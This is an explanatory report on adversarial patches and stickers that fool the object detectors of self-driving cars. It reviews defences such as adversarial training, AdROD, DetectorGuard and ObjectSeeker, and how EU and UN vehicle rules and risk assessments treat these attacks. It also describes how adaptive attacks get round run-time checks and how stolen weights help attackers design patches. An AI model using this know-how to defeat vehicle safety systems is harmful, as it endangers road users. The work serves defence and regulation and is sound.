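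## Defences against adversarial inputs and what they guarantee

Engineers can defend a detector by training it on attacked images, changing its weights from one frame to the next, running it on partly covered images so that a patch can't affect every result, or monitoring its output for signs of an attack. Many of these defences work well against attacks that existed before them. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test.

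### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for the weights *w* that give the lowest loss under the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over *w*: E[ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; *w*), *y*) ], with |*d*(*i*)| ≤ *e* for every *i*,

where E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training. Because each update changes the weights, it calls for a new attack. With ten-step PGD, the computer calculates ten gradients for the pixels before it calculates one for the weights, so training takes about 11 times as long.

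Winter and colleagues reduced the computation by attacking the training images once, in advance, and then fine-tuning a YOLOv3 detector on the results. Even so, running the slow OSFD attack on the roughly 5,000 training images of Pascal VOC 2007 would take about 61 hours on one graphics card. The table shows the detector's mAP after different kinds of fine-tuning. CAA and EBAD, both run at their strongest settings, mainly change an object's class. OSFD distorts the detector's features and causes errors of every kind.

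| Fine-tuned on | No attack | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA images | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD images | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on the mixture lowered the score on clean images by 2.8 points and raised scores under attack by between 46 and 64 points. Mixing in clean images, so that only a quarter of the training images carried the CAA attack, recovered only about 2 points on clean images and reduced the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

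These gains probably overstate the protection. The detector trained on OSFD images scored 73.9 under a weaker version of CAA and 73.5 with no attack, so it did slightly better under attack. Winter and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated the test attacks for the retrained weights, and this result suggests that the attacks no longer fitted them.

Patches are harder to train against because they can appear anywhere in a scene. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating training patches, describes making a new patch at every training step as impractical for a detector, and notes that the detector may learn to resist only the patches it has seen. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a detector trained on patched stop signs. One type of patch hid stop signs from an undefended detector in 70.1% of images and from the trained one in 15.3%. But a square patch on people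 succeeded 64.6% of the time against the trained detector, compared with 58.7% against the undefended one. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but a carmaker could easily repeat the comparison.

### Detectors that change with every frame

That rival defence, AdROD, gives the attacker no fixed set of weights to attack. For each frame, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) generates the weights of ten different detectors from random numbers.

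Generating every weight would need a hypernetwork of 635 million parameters for a small YOLO detector. AdROD instead keeps the original weights *W* and generates a correction,

*W*(new) = *W* + *B* · *A*,

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. For a layer with 256 by 256 weights, *B* is 256 by 4 and *A* is 4 by 256, so the hypernetwork has to produce 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces it to about 10 million parameters. The same random numbers also determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image. Each generated detector learns to read images with its own shuffle, so a patch reaches each of the ten in a different form. Training uses only clean images and penalises detectors whose weights are too similar.

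AdROD-I, the continuous version, runs all ten detectors on every frame. It keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps weaker ones only if they are among the ten on which the detectors disagree most. A patch seldom works on every detector, so the detectors tend to disagree about a hidden object, whereas ordinary false detections are more consistent. AdROD-I then merges the results with those of the original detector. On a small vehicle computer, it processed 5.4 frames per second, compared with 66.9 for the undefended detector. AdROD-II runs the ten detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It adds about 3% to the running time when there is no attack and averaged 13.9 frames per second during one.

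Wu and colleagues define a weak attacker, who designs a patch against the undefended detector, and a strong attacker, who knows the whole defence except the random numbers drawn while the car is driving.

AdROD-I reduced the weak attacker's success rates from 37.5–91.3% to 8.8–28.8% across ten kinds of digitally added patch. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed, mislabelled or badly located the object. In a drive towards a stop sign with a printed patch, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. Without a defence, it succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The defence did less well in a third-party security challenge, where the car travelled at 20 km/h and the sign looked smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II.

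In a driving simulator, neither version of AdROD missed a patched stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed one because it had too few frames to detect the disappearance. AdROD-I missed none at that speed, even when the simulated detector ran at 5 to 10 frames per second.

The strong attacker generates their own detectors and looks for the patch that best hides the sign on average across them. The strong attacker's best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time against AdROD-I, compared with 19.5% for the weak attacker's patch. Wu and colleagues also tried to exploit AdROD-I's selection rule by penalising disagreement between the detectors, but this made the attack weaker.

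These results are encouraging, but the strong attack seems to have been poorly optimised. With full knowledge and ten generated detectors, it succeeded only 16.9% of the time. That is less than the weak attack, and less than the strong attack with two detectors, even though an attacker with ten could ignore eight of them. The same patch succeeded only 23.4% of the time against the undefended detector, compared with 72.8% for the weak attacker's patch. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variety of detectors makes optimisation harder. That may be true, but an attacker with more computing time or a better search method might still find an effective patch.

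### DetectorGuard: a box or an alarm

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given input. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for object detectors against patches that hide objects. The method compares the output of an ordinary detector with that of a second network that is less accurate but much harder to manipulate.

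Each feature in the second network depends on a square of 33 by 33 pixels. Neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416-by-416-pixel image.

The network then slides a window across the features and adds up the evidence for each class, counting negative evidence as zero. This produces a map of where objects are likely to be. If the map shows a large cluster of high values where the ordinary detector has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the ordinary detector has a box where the map shows nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so the second network's misses don't discard correct detections.

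The proof treats each patch position separately. At worst, an attacker can reduce all the evidence that the patch touches to zero. Suppose the windows around a pedestrian have an average score of 50, and features within the patch's reach contribute 15. Then at least 35 remains whatever the patch looks like, above the threshold of 32 that Xiang and Mittal used for Pascal VOC. If a large enough cluster of windows stays above the threshold for every permitted patch position, the pedestrian is certified.

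For a certified object, DetectorGuard will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm. The guarantee covers one square patch with any content, measuring 32 by 32 pixels, or about 0.6% of the image. It doesn't cover a second patch, a misclassified object or the detection of an object that isn't there.

Xiang and Mittal's defence, tested with a YOLOv4 detector on KITTI's driving images, certified 30.6% of objects against patches far from the object, 10.9% against patches close to it and 2.1% against patches on it. The defence lowered the detector's average precision on clean images by less than a percentage point, but raised false alarms on 1.7% of them. At 30 frames per second, that would average about one false alarm every two seconds, although they would probably come in clusters.

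### ObjectSeeker: covering half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, covers first one side and then the other. An ordinary detector runs on the resulting 120 partly covered images and on the original.

If a patch lies entirely to the left of some line, covering the left side removes it. The attacker then has no influence on what the detector finds on the right. ObjectSeeker tries every line, so it doesn't require the patch's location.

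The same car may appear in dozens of the covered images, so ObjectSeeker has to combine the results. It deletes a box from a covered image if a box of the same class from the original image contains more than 60% of its area, then merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily. An attacker could try to create a false box that causes a correct one to be deleted, so the proof has to rule this out.

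Suppose a pedestrian fills 10,000 pixels, and the detector finds a box of 6,000 pixels in an image where the patch is covered. Of those, 500 lie outside the pedestrian. To delete this box, another box must contain more than 60% of it, or 3,600 pixels. At most 500 of these can lie outside the pedestrian, so the other box must still cover more than 3,100 pixels of the pedestrian, or 31%. In general, the guaranteed share is

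(0.6 · |*m*| − |*m* outside *g*|) / |*g*|,

where |*m*| is the area of the box found in the covered image and |*g*| the area of the object. An object is certified if, for every permitted patch position, some covering hides the patch and yields a box for which this share exceeds a chosen minimum. In the main results the minimum is zero, so the guarantee is only that some box of the right class will overlap the object. That box could be far too large. A stricter version, which requires an IoU above 0.5, works only for patches far from the object and certified 48.3% of objects on Pascal VOC.

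Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences using the same detector and one square patch covering 1% of the image. The table gives the percentage of objects certified. They set the detector to find 80% of objects in clean VOC images and 60% in COCO, which limited how many they could certify.

| Defence and images | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, Pascal VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
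| ObjectSeeker, Pascal VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

The last column, which matters most for a patterned T-shirt or a sticker on a sign, has the lowest figures. One reason is that 47.2% of COCO's objects are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them completely. The low figures are consistent with Wu and colleagues' tests, in which ObjectSeeker reduced the success rate of one stop-sign patch only from 70.1% to 60.2% and made no difference to a patch in a fixed position on a car.

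A limit of 1% of the image also corresponds to different physical patch sizes at different distances. In a 640-by-640-pixel image, it allows a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. The 60-centimetre poster from the earlier example is within the limit at 10 metres, where it measures 60 by 60 pixels, but well over it at 5 metres. Certification against patches on the object weakens as the patch grows, while the certified shares for patches elsewhere barely change up to a patch size of 10% of the image. The proof covers any pixel values, including patterns that no printer could produce.

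Xiang and colleagues also tried two patches of 0.5% each and reported shares of 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1%. But they checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of patch positions in 200 images, so these figures are estimates, not proofs.

Running the detector 121 times takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues measured a running time 96.6 times the normal one. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second, but needed eight graphics processors and further optimisation.

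### Certificates for small changes, and newer work

Randomised smoothing protects against small changes spread over the whole image. It runs a classifier on many copies of an image with random noise of standard deviation *σ* and returns the most common label. *Position* (2025) gives the size of change that provably can't alter the result:

*r* = (*σ* / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where *p*₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, *p*₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. This is an L2 size, with colour values between 0 and 1. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 17, so certificates like this say nothing about stickers.

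Median smoothing, a variant for detectors, gives guarantees for both the class and the coordinates of a box. According to Lébé and colleagues, its inventors ran the detector 2,000 times for each result. At 66.9 frames per second, the speed Wu and colleagues measured for their undefended detector, 2,000 runs would take about 30 seconds per image.

Progress since ObjectSeeker has been mainly on classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which also covers parts of an image in turn and guarantees a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, HiCert can certify an image that the model misclassified to begin with, or whose covered copies received different labels. However, it protects a classifier's label rather than a detector's list of boxes.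 Winter and colleagues' February 2026 review lists no certified patch defence for detectors later than ObjectSeeker.

### Checks while the car is driving

Software can also look for signs of an attack by comparing the detector's output across frames, as AdROD-II does. A real object usually shrinks or moves gradually out of view, so if a tracked object vanishes at full size and stays missing for three frames, the software treats this as a possible attack. In the outdoor test, waiting one frame instead of three reduced the attack's success from 5.8% to 3.3%, but ordinary detection errors then triggered the defence almost constantly. The check can't work on an object that the detector never found. It could also miss an attack that shifts an object's bounding box sideways, since the object never disappears.

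Comparing sensors can expose an attack that affects only one of them. With the miss rates from the earlier example, 90% for the attacked camera and 5% for the lidar, the two sensors disagree in 86% of frames if their errors are independent. If the camera misses 10% without the attack, they disagree in 14%, so about a second of frames would be enough to distinguish an attack from normal operation.

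Other checks look for unusual inputs. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a network trained to find and remove patches, Jedi looks for areas with unusually complex texture, and local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SAC reduced the success rate of a square patch near a traffic light from 44.3% to 5.7%. SAC had no effect on four kinds of patch on stop signs, whose shapes and textures differed from those it was designed to find.

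When a check raises an alarm, the car needs a safe way to respond. Xiang and Mittal suggest giving control back to the driver, which isn't possible in a car without one. If the car brakes or pulls over instead, an attacker can stop it by setting off the alarm.

### Why defences fail against an attacker who knows them

An attacker who knows about a check can include it in the optimisation:

minimise *L*(hide) + *c* · *L*(check),

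where the first term falls as the object disappears, the second falls as the check becomes less suspicious, and *c* sets the balance. If the check reacts to sharp texture, for example, the second term can be a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Wu and colleagues tested a smooth patch of this kind on stop signs. It succeeded 37.5% of the time with no defence, 41.4% with LGS and 48.3% with Jedi, so both defences made matters worse. Winter and colleagues describe a similar contest over context. A system called SCEME flags objects that don't fit their surroundings, and a later attack, ADC, fools the detector while keeping the objects plausible together.

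Xiang and colleagues note that researchers have broken many patch defences for classifiers in this way. A defence that relies on a feature of existing attacks, such as square patches or noisy textures, fails once an attacker avoids that feature. Other defences, such as compressing the image or adding a step with no useful gradient, only disrupt the search for an attack. An attack designed for the undefended detector may then fail even though an effective pattern still exists. The attacker can often approximate the missing gradient, use a surrogate model or search using only the detector's scores. Randomised defences have a similar weakness, because an attacker can average over the randomness as they do over distances and viewing angles.

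A failed adaptive attack is good evidence for a defence only if the testers tried hard to make the attack succeed. The defence's designers usually run the test, and they have little reason to keep improving an attack that would discredit their own work.

### A measured rate or a proved bound

Tests of adversarial training, AdROD and run-time checks show how often the tested attacks succeeded. Statistics can make that estimate more precise, but can't extend it to other attacks. If a patch fails in all of 300 independent trials, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but this bound doesn't apply to the next patch, which the attacker will choose because it works. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise describes such results as evidence that a model may be robust, which a stronger attack could overturn.

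DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker can certify that no attack, including future ones, will hide a particular object, provided the attack uses only one patch of a specified size in a specified region. A carmaker can't guarantee anything about an object without a certificate, although such an object isn't necessarily easy to hide, since the proof may be too conservative.

Even a certificate covers only one object in one image. Checking it requires the object's correct box, which people have drawn on test images but a car on the road doesn't have. The car can run ObjectSeeker, but it can't check whether the pedestrian ahead is among the 18% or so for whom the proof would hold. That percentage was measured on one set of photographs and could be quite different on a rainy street.

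*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes giving classifiers a weaker guarantee that takes less computation. A fast test accepts some inputs as robust, and the guarantee limits how often, on average over future data, the test accepts an input that isn't robust. This suits hazards that arise by chance, but an attacker who can choose the street, the hour and the pedestrian may be able to pick a case where the test is wrong.

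## What approval rules and risk assessments require

To get a car approved in the EU, a manufacturer has to meet UN cybersecurity rules, which don't mention learned models or adversarial images. The rules require the manufacturer to assess every relevant risk, treat the risks it identifies and show an approval authority how it did so. Whether anyone considers a patterned sticker therefore depends mostly on the manufacturer's assessment and on how closely the authority examines it.

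### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to nearly every kind of road vehicle with an electronic control unit. UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, treat and monitor risks. The certificate is valid for up to three years. For each new type of vehicle, the manufacturer must also identify the critical elements, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and test whether its security measures work.

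The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle. It need only test a sample of the measures, mainly those addressing risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high. The manufacturer's rating of the risk from adversarial stickers can therefore determine whether an independent body tests for them.

An annex lists more than 60 examples of attacks that every assessment must consider, and the authority has to refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any of them. Most concern networks, updates, servers and stored data. The entry closest to a manipulated scene covers manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, wouldn't help against a poster, because the person who puts it up needs no access to the car. Another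 entry covers interference with sensors, which could include a lamp aimed at a camera, but its remedy is to secure systems that have remote access.

Elsewhere, the annex suggests countering attempts to circumvent monitoring systems by comparing data from different sources. This remedy fits better, and a car can do much the same with its camera and lidar data.

The assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk" beyond the annex, and where a listed remedy is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another. After a decade of published attacks on detectors, it would be hard to argue that adversarial patches are irrelevant to a car that steers by camera. A manufacturer could still argue that a printed poster falls outside UNECE's definition of cybersecurity, which is protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, but the annex includes magnets, which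 are a similarly unusual cyber threat.

The annex treats theft of a model as piracy. It lists the extraction of proprietary software and of cryptographic keys, and its remedies are access control and secure key storage. Model weights are more like data than software, but they probably belong here because the heading covers both data and code. These entries address break-ins like the TU Berlin team's, but they don't mention that a thief could use a stolen detector to design attacks on every other car that runs it. The annex also omits copying a detector through queries and reconstructing its training images. Its privacy entry covers the car's owner but leaves out the pedestrians in the training set.

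After approval, the manufacturer has to watch for new attacks and report at least once a year. The vehicle must also provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks, though the regulation doesn't specify which data. A log of network traffic might satisfy an assessor but be useless for investigating an attack that used a poster to fool the object detector.

Two provisions could help an authority that wanted to go further. First, it must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't supplied enough information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity. The manufacturer can't withhold information as a trade secret, because the authority has to keep it confidential. This gives the authority some leverage to ask how a detector performs under attack. Second, authorities have to share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels in a common database. If they disagree, a UNECE working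 party agrees on an interpretation that binds them all. Adversarial testing could presumably become standard practice this way, without any change to the regulation.

### Software updates and retrained detectors

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to operate a certified system for managing software updates and have it reassessed at least every three years, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), a report by EU governments with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The rules apply to a detector retrained as a defence, because it reaches cars as an update. They don't cover putting up a poster or copying the model's weights, because neither attack changes the car's software.

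Retraining can make a detector more accurate on ordinary images but easier to fool. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can demand new tests. A manufacturer that never measured how well the old detector withstood attacks could not tell whether the new one is worse.

### The EU's rules for automated driving systems

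*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets requirements for the automated driving system (ADS) of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area and cars that park themselves. The ADS must detect and respond to road users, obstacles and traffic signs. For example, at speeds of up to 60 km/h it must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, with no exception for a pedestrian whose shirt has a pattern that confuses the detector.

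The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, both when something breaks and when everything works as designed. The regulation calls the second kind of protection operational safety, which covers false and missed detections, disturbances such as fog and shadows, and foreseeable misuse by occupants and other road users. A sticker that hides a car causes a missed detection, which fits this definition, but deliberately deceiving the camera fits less well because it is neither a disturbance like fog nor obviously a road user's mistake.

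The manufacturer's hazard analysis must also cover "intentional tampering" with the ADS and cybersecurity threats, though the regulation leaves the latter to the analysis under Regulation 155. With the work divided this way, both analyses could omit the sticker. Safety engineers may regard it as an attack and leave it to their security colleagues, who may exclude it because nobody gained access to the vehicle. The European Commission requires effective communication between the two departments, but each could follow its own rules and still omit the sticker.

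The regulation's measure of acceptable risk is also hard to apply to attacks. Its indicative limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 10 hours a day operates for 3.65 million hours a year, so the limit allows an average of about 0.4 deaths a year. Manufacturers can use test driving and simulation to estimate how many deaths ordinary errors would cause, but they have no comparable data on how many an attacker would add.

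The required logs also provide limited evidence for investigating an attack. The ADS must log events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision, with the reason, time, position and software version. Camera images are not required, so the log might not be enough to tell an attack from an accidental error.

In March 2026 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Any information the parking system relies on from outside the vehicle, such as data from a car park's sensors, must be secure. The collision tests place an object in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or on a ramp, or move one across it. None of them involves an attempt to deceive the sensors, but the approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand additional scenarios within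 the system's operating conditions.

The amendment came as the EU was easing a rule that let manufacturers register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) removed that limit for vehicles with automated valet parking. A single weakness in a detector could then affect far more cars, although low speeds in car parks limit the harm.

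### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in two votes. The rules are the same but belong to two different treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

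Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. To stop it, 13 of the 62 members would have to object by the end of January 2027. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour.

The rules require an audited safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor and report on the vehicles' performance after sale. They also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the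 regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describe the rules as relying more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

A safety case could suit adversarial attacks quite well because it can include results from new attacks designed against the particular detector. With a fixed test, a manufacturer can prepare in advance, for example by training its detector on the one patch that every laboratory uses. But the manufacturer decides which claims a safety case makes and which evidence to collect, so a weak one might cover fog and heavy rain but leave out attackers.

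The performance standard may also matter, because an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Such a driver would see a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt, so a car that drives on regardless performs worse in that situation. A manufacturer could reply that the standard applies to driving overall, where such T-shirts are extremely rare.

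GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation without mentioning adversarial inputs or model theft. How the regulation applies to these threats will depend largely on how authorities interpret its general requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document submitted to the forum's November 2026 session covers critical situations and the structure of a safety case. The guidance could specify what evidence about attacks an authority should expect. A separate presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposes an AI management system, which would regulate training data and model development through company processes instead of technical requirements.

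### The AI Act's indirect route to vehicles

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names the attacks that the vehicle rules leave out. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which include model inversion and membership inference. It sets no maximum attack success rate and no test that a system must pass.

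These requirements don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Fernández Llorca (2025) explains that the Commission must incorporate them into the delegated and implementing acts it adopts under vehicle law. Until an act does so, a carmaker has no specific duty under Article 15 to defend its detector. The March 2026 regulation on valet parking is an implementing act for an automated driving system, and its recitals don't mention the AI Act.

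The route is also open only to AI systems that count as safety components. A car's object detector clearly qualifies under the AI Act's definition, which also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, though the narrower definition in machinery law would exclude it. Fernández Llorca calls for a clear decision on which of the many AI systems in a car qualify.

| Rules | Manipulated scenes | Adversarial inputs | Theft or inversion of the model |
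|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Implied by sensor manipulation | Not named | Theft implied by software extraction, inversion absent |
| UN Regulation 156 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU 2022/1426, as amended | Implied by missed detections and tampering | Not in the list of hazards, left to Regulation 155 | Left to Regulation 155 |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Possibly implied by the safety case | Not in the published summaries | Not in the published summaries |
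| AI Act, Article 15 | Implied by adversarial examples | Named | Confidentiality attacks named |

### China and the United States

China voted for the global technical regulation and is writing its own version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UNECE meeting in January 2026 that the national regulation is based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. If these include fixed tests, manufacturers would be easier to compare but could also prepare for the tests more easily. China is not a member of the 1958 agreement, so European approval doesn't allow a car to be sold there, and a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to make its case about attacks twice.

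The United States also voted for the technical regulation, but manufacturers there still certify their own vehicles. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including on how it could relate to future domestic rules. NHTSA has also studied how 81 federal safety standards apply to automated vehicles, but that research dealt with fitting unconventional designs to the standards, not with attacks on cameras. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew and streamline its incident reporting requirements for ADS and driver assistance systems. Incident reports could reveal a pattern of unusual crashes, but they probably wouldn't identify an adversarial poster as the cause. For now, the manufacturer's general responsibility for safety defects may be the most relevant US law. If researchers showed that a printed pattern reliably hid pedestrians from a production car, NHTSA might treat the weakness as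 a defect.

### Rating a sticker that hides a car

All of these rules rely to some degree on the manufacturer's judgement of which risks matter. The usual method for security risks is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from ISO/SAE 21434. Regulation 155 cites this standard as an example of what an authority's staff should know, but doesn't require its use. For safety risks, engineers use the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) from ISO 26262.

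Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose doing both together for the neural networks in a car's perception system. They assume the car drives itself at least part of the time. In one of their examples, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road.

| Step | Hazard analysis (HARA) | Threat analysis (TARA) |
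|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the item | Camera-based perception that sends a list of objects to the planner | The same |
| 2. Identify functions and assets | The function is to interpret the scene correctly | The asset is the perception output, whose integrity needs protection |
| 3. Describe what can go wrong | A crafted input causes a missed or misclassified object | A sticker makes the network miss a vehicle |
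| 4. Rate it | Severity, exposure and controllability | High impact (possible crash) and medium feasibility (the attacker must get close) |
| 5. Decide what to do | Set a safety goal of perception that withstands manipulation | Treat the risk as high and reduce it with physical robustness and adversarial training |

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm. Together, the scores give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, which matches the lookup table in the standard. Pavlitska and colleagues give attacks the worst controllability score because a driverless car has nobody to take over.

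The exposure score is easy to get wrong for an attack. It describes how often the car is in the relevant driving situation, and following another vehicle is so common that it scores 4. With 3 for severity and 3 for controllability, the total is 10 and the level is D. An engineer who scored the rarity of adversarial stickers instead might choose 1, which would give a total of 7 and the lenient level A. The TARA avoids this problem because it rates how hard an attack would be rather than how often it happens.

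That question is harder than the medium rating suggests. The rating is based on the attacker having to get close, which accounts for placing the sticker but not for designing it. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) list what published attacks need: the model's parameters, its outputs, control of its input or a physical object in the right place. They consider access to the parameters unrealistic in many cases, and note that even an attacker with a physical patch has to know which road the car will use. The tests on production cars support their doubts, since the cars still detected most of the altered traffic signs.

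Feasibility might therefore be low for an outsider with a public surrogate but high for a supplier's engineer who has the weights, because only the printing and placing remain. A single medium rating hides this difference, so a TARA would be more useful if it treated the two as separate threats. Ratings can also go out of date quickly, since publishing a car's weights would make every attack on its detector more feasible the same day. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep the assessment current, which should mean revising these ratings after a leak.

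In Pavlitska and colleagues' table, a medium-impact threat has medium risk if its feasibility is medium, and low risk if its feasibility is low. If the same pattern holds for high impact, rating the sticker's feasibility as low would reduce its risk from high to medium. Because authorities focus their tests on high risks, that change could exclude the sticker from the sample they test.

The impact rating is also a simplification. It is based on the fact that a missed vehicle can lead to a crash, but radar, lidar or the tracker may prevent one. Manufacturers could refine the rating by testing the complete vehicle. They would need to avoid counting the same safeguard twice by lowering both the impact and the feasibility ratings because the lidar would catch the error.

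### Threats that the published ratings miss

The threat table in Pavlitska and colleagues' paper covers integrity, availability and non-repudiation, which here means being able to trace why the network made a decision. It includes no threats to confidentiality, such as model inversion, membership inference or theft of the weights, because the paper focuses on the weaknesses of neural networks in driving. It excludes assets that those weaknesses don't directly affect, including the system for training and updating the model.

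A TARA can cover confidentiality, which the paper lists among the properties that the method considers. UNECE also includes a breach of confidentiality among the possible impacts of an attack. A manufacturer could list the weights as an asset, with the threat that someone extracts them from a car and uses them to design patches. The impact might be high, since every car with the same version would be exposed, while the feasibility would depend on how well the car's computer protects its keys. The manufacturer could also list the reconstruction of training images, probably with a lower impact for an ordinary driving detector, because its pedestrian class doesn't represent any particular person.

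Rating each threat separately can still understate the risk. Suppose theft of the model's weights is rated low risk because it has low feasibility and only commercial impact. An adversarial sticker has high impact but is also rated low in feasibility, because the attacker is assumed not to have the weights. Neither entry covers a thief who sells the weights to someone who uses them to design a sticker. The assessment needs a third entry for the whole sequence, with the sticker's impact and a feasibility rating that reflects both steps.

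Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, cover a wider range of attacks, reviewing more than 170 papers on attacks against AI in vehicles, including privacy breaches and unauthorised copying of models. They rated attacks by exposure and severity. Pavlitska and colleagues, who use impact and feasibility, note that this earlier work was not a complete TARA. Severity and impact are close enough to compare, but exposure differs from feasibility because a system can be exposed to an attack that is still very difficult to carry out.

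Grosse and Alahi also call for more realistic security evaluations and more research on transfer and complete systems. The sticker's medium rating depends on these uncertainties, because an outsider's patch has to transfer to the car's detector and then affect the whole car.

Researchers disagree about the risk of attacks on a detector's training data. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it easy to slip manipulated images into the data and rate the risk as high. Marchiori and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis because they expect carmakers to produce their own training data and check it by hand. The high rating better suits a manufacturer that collects images from thousands of customers' cars and labels them automatically, while leaving the attacks out better suits one that films everything with its own test vehicles. A published rating therefore can't replace an assessment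 of the manufacturer's own data and suppliers.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Older safety standards give little guidance on neural networks. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera performing badly in low sun.

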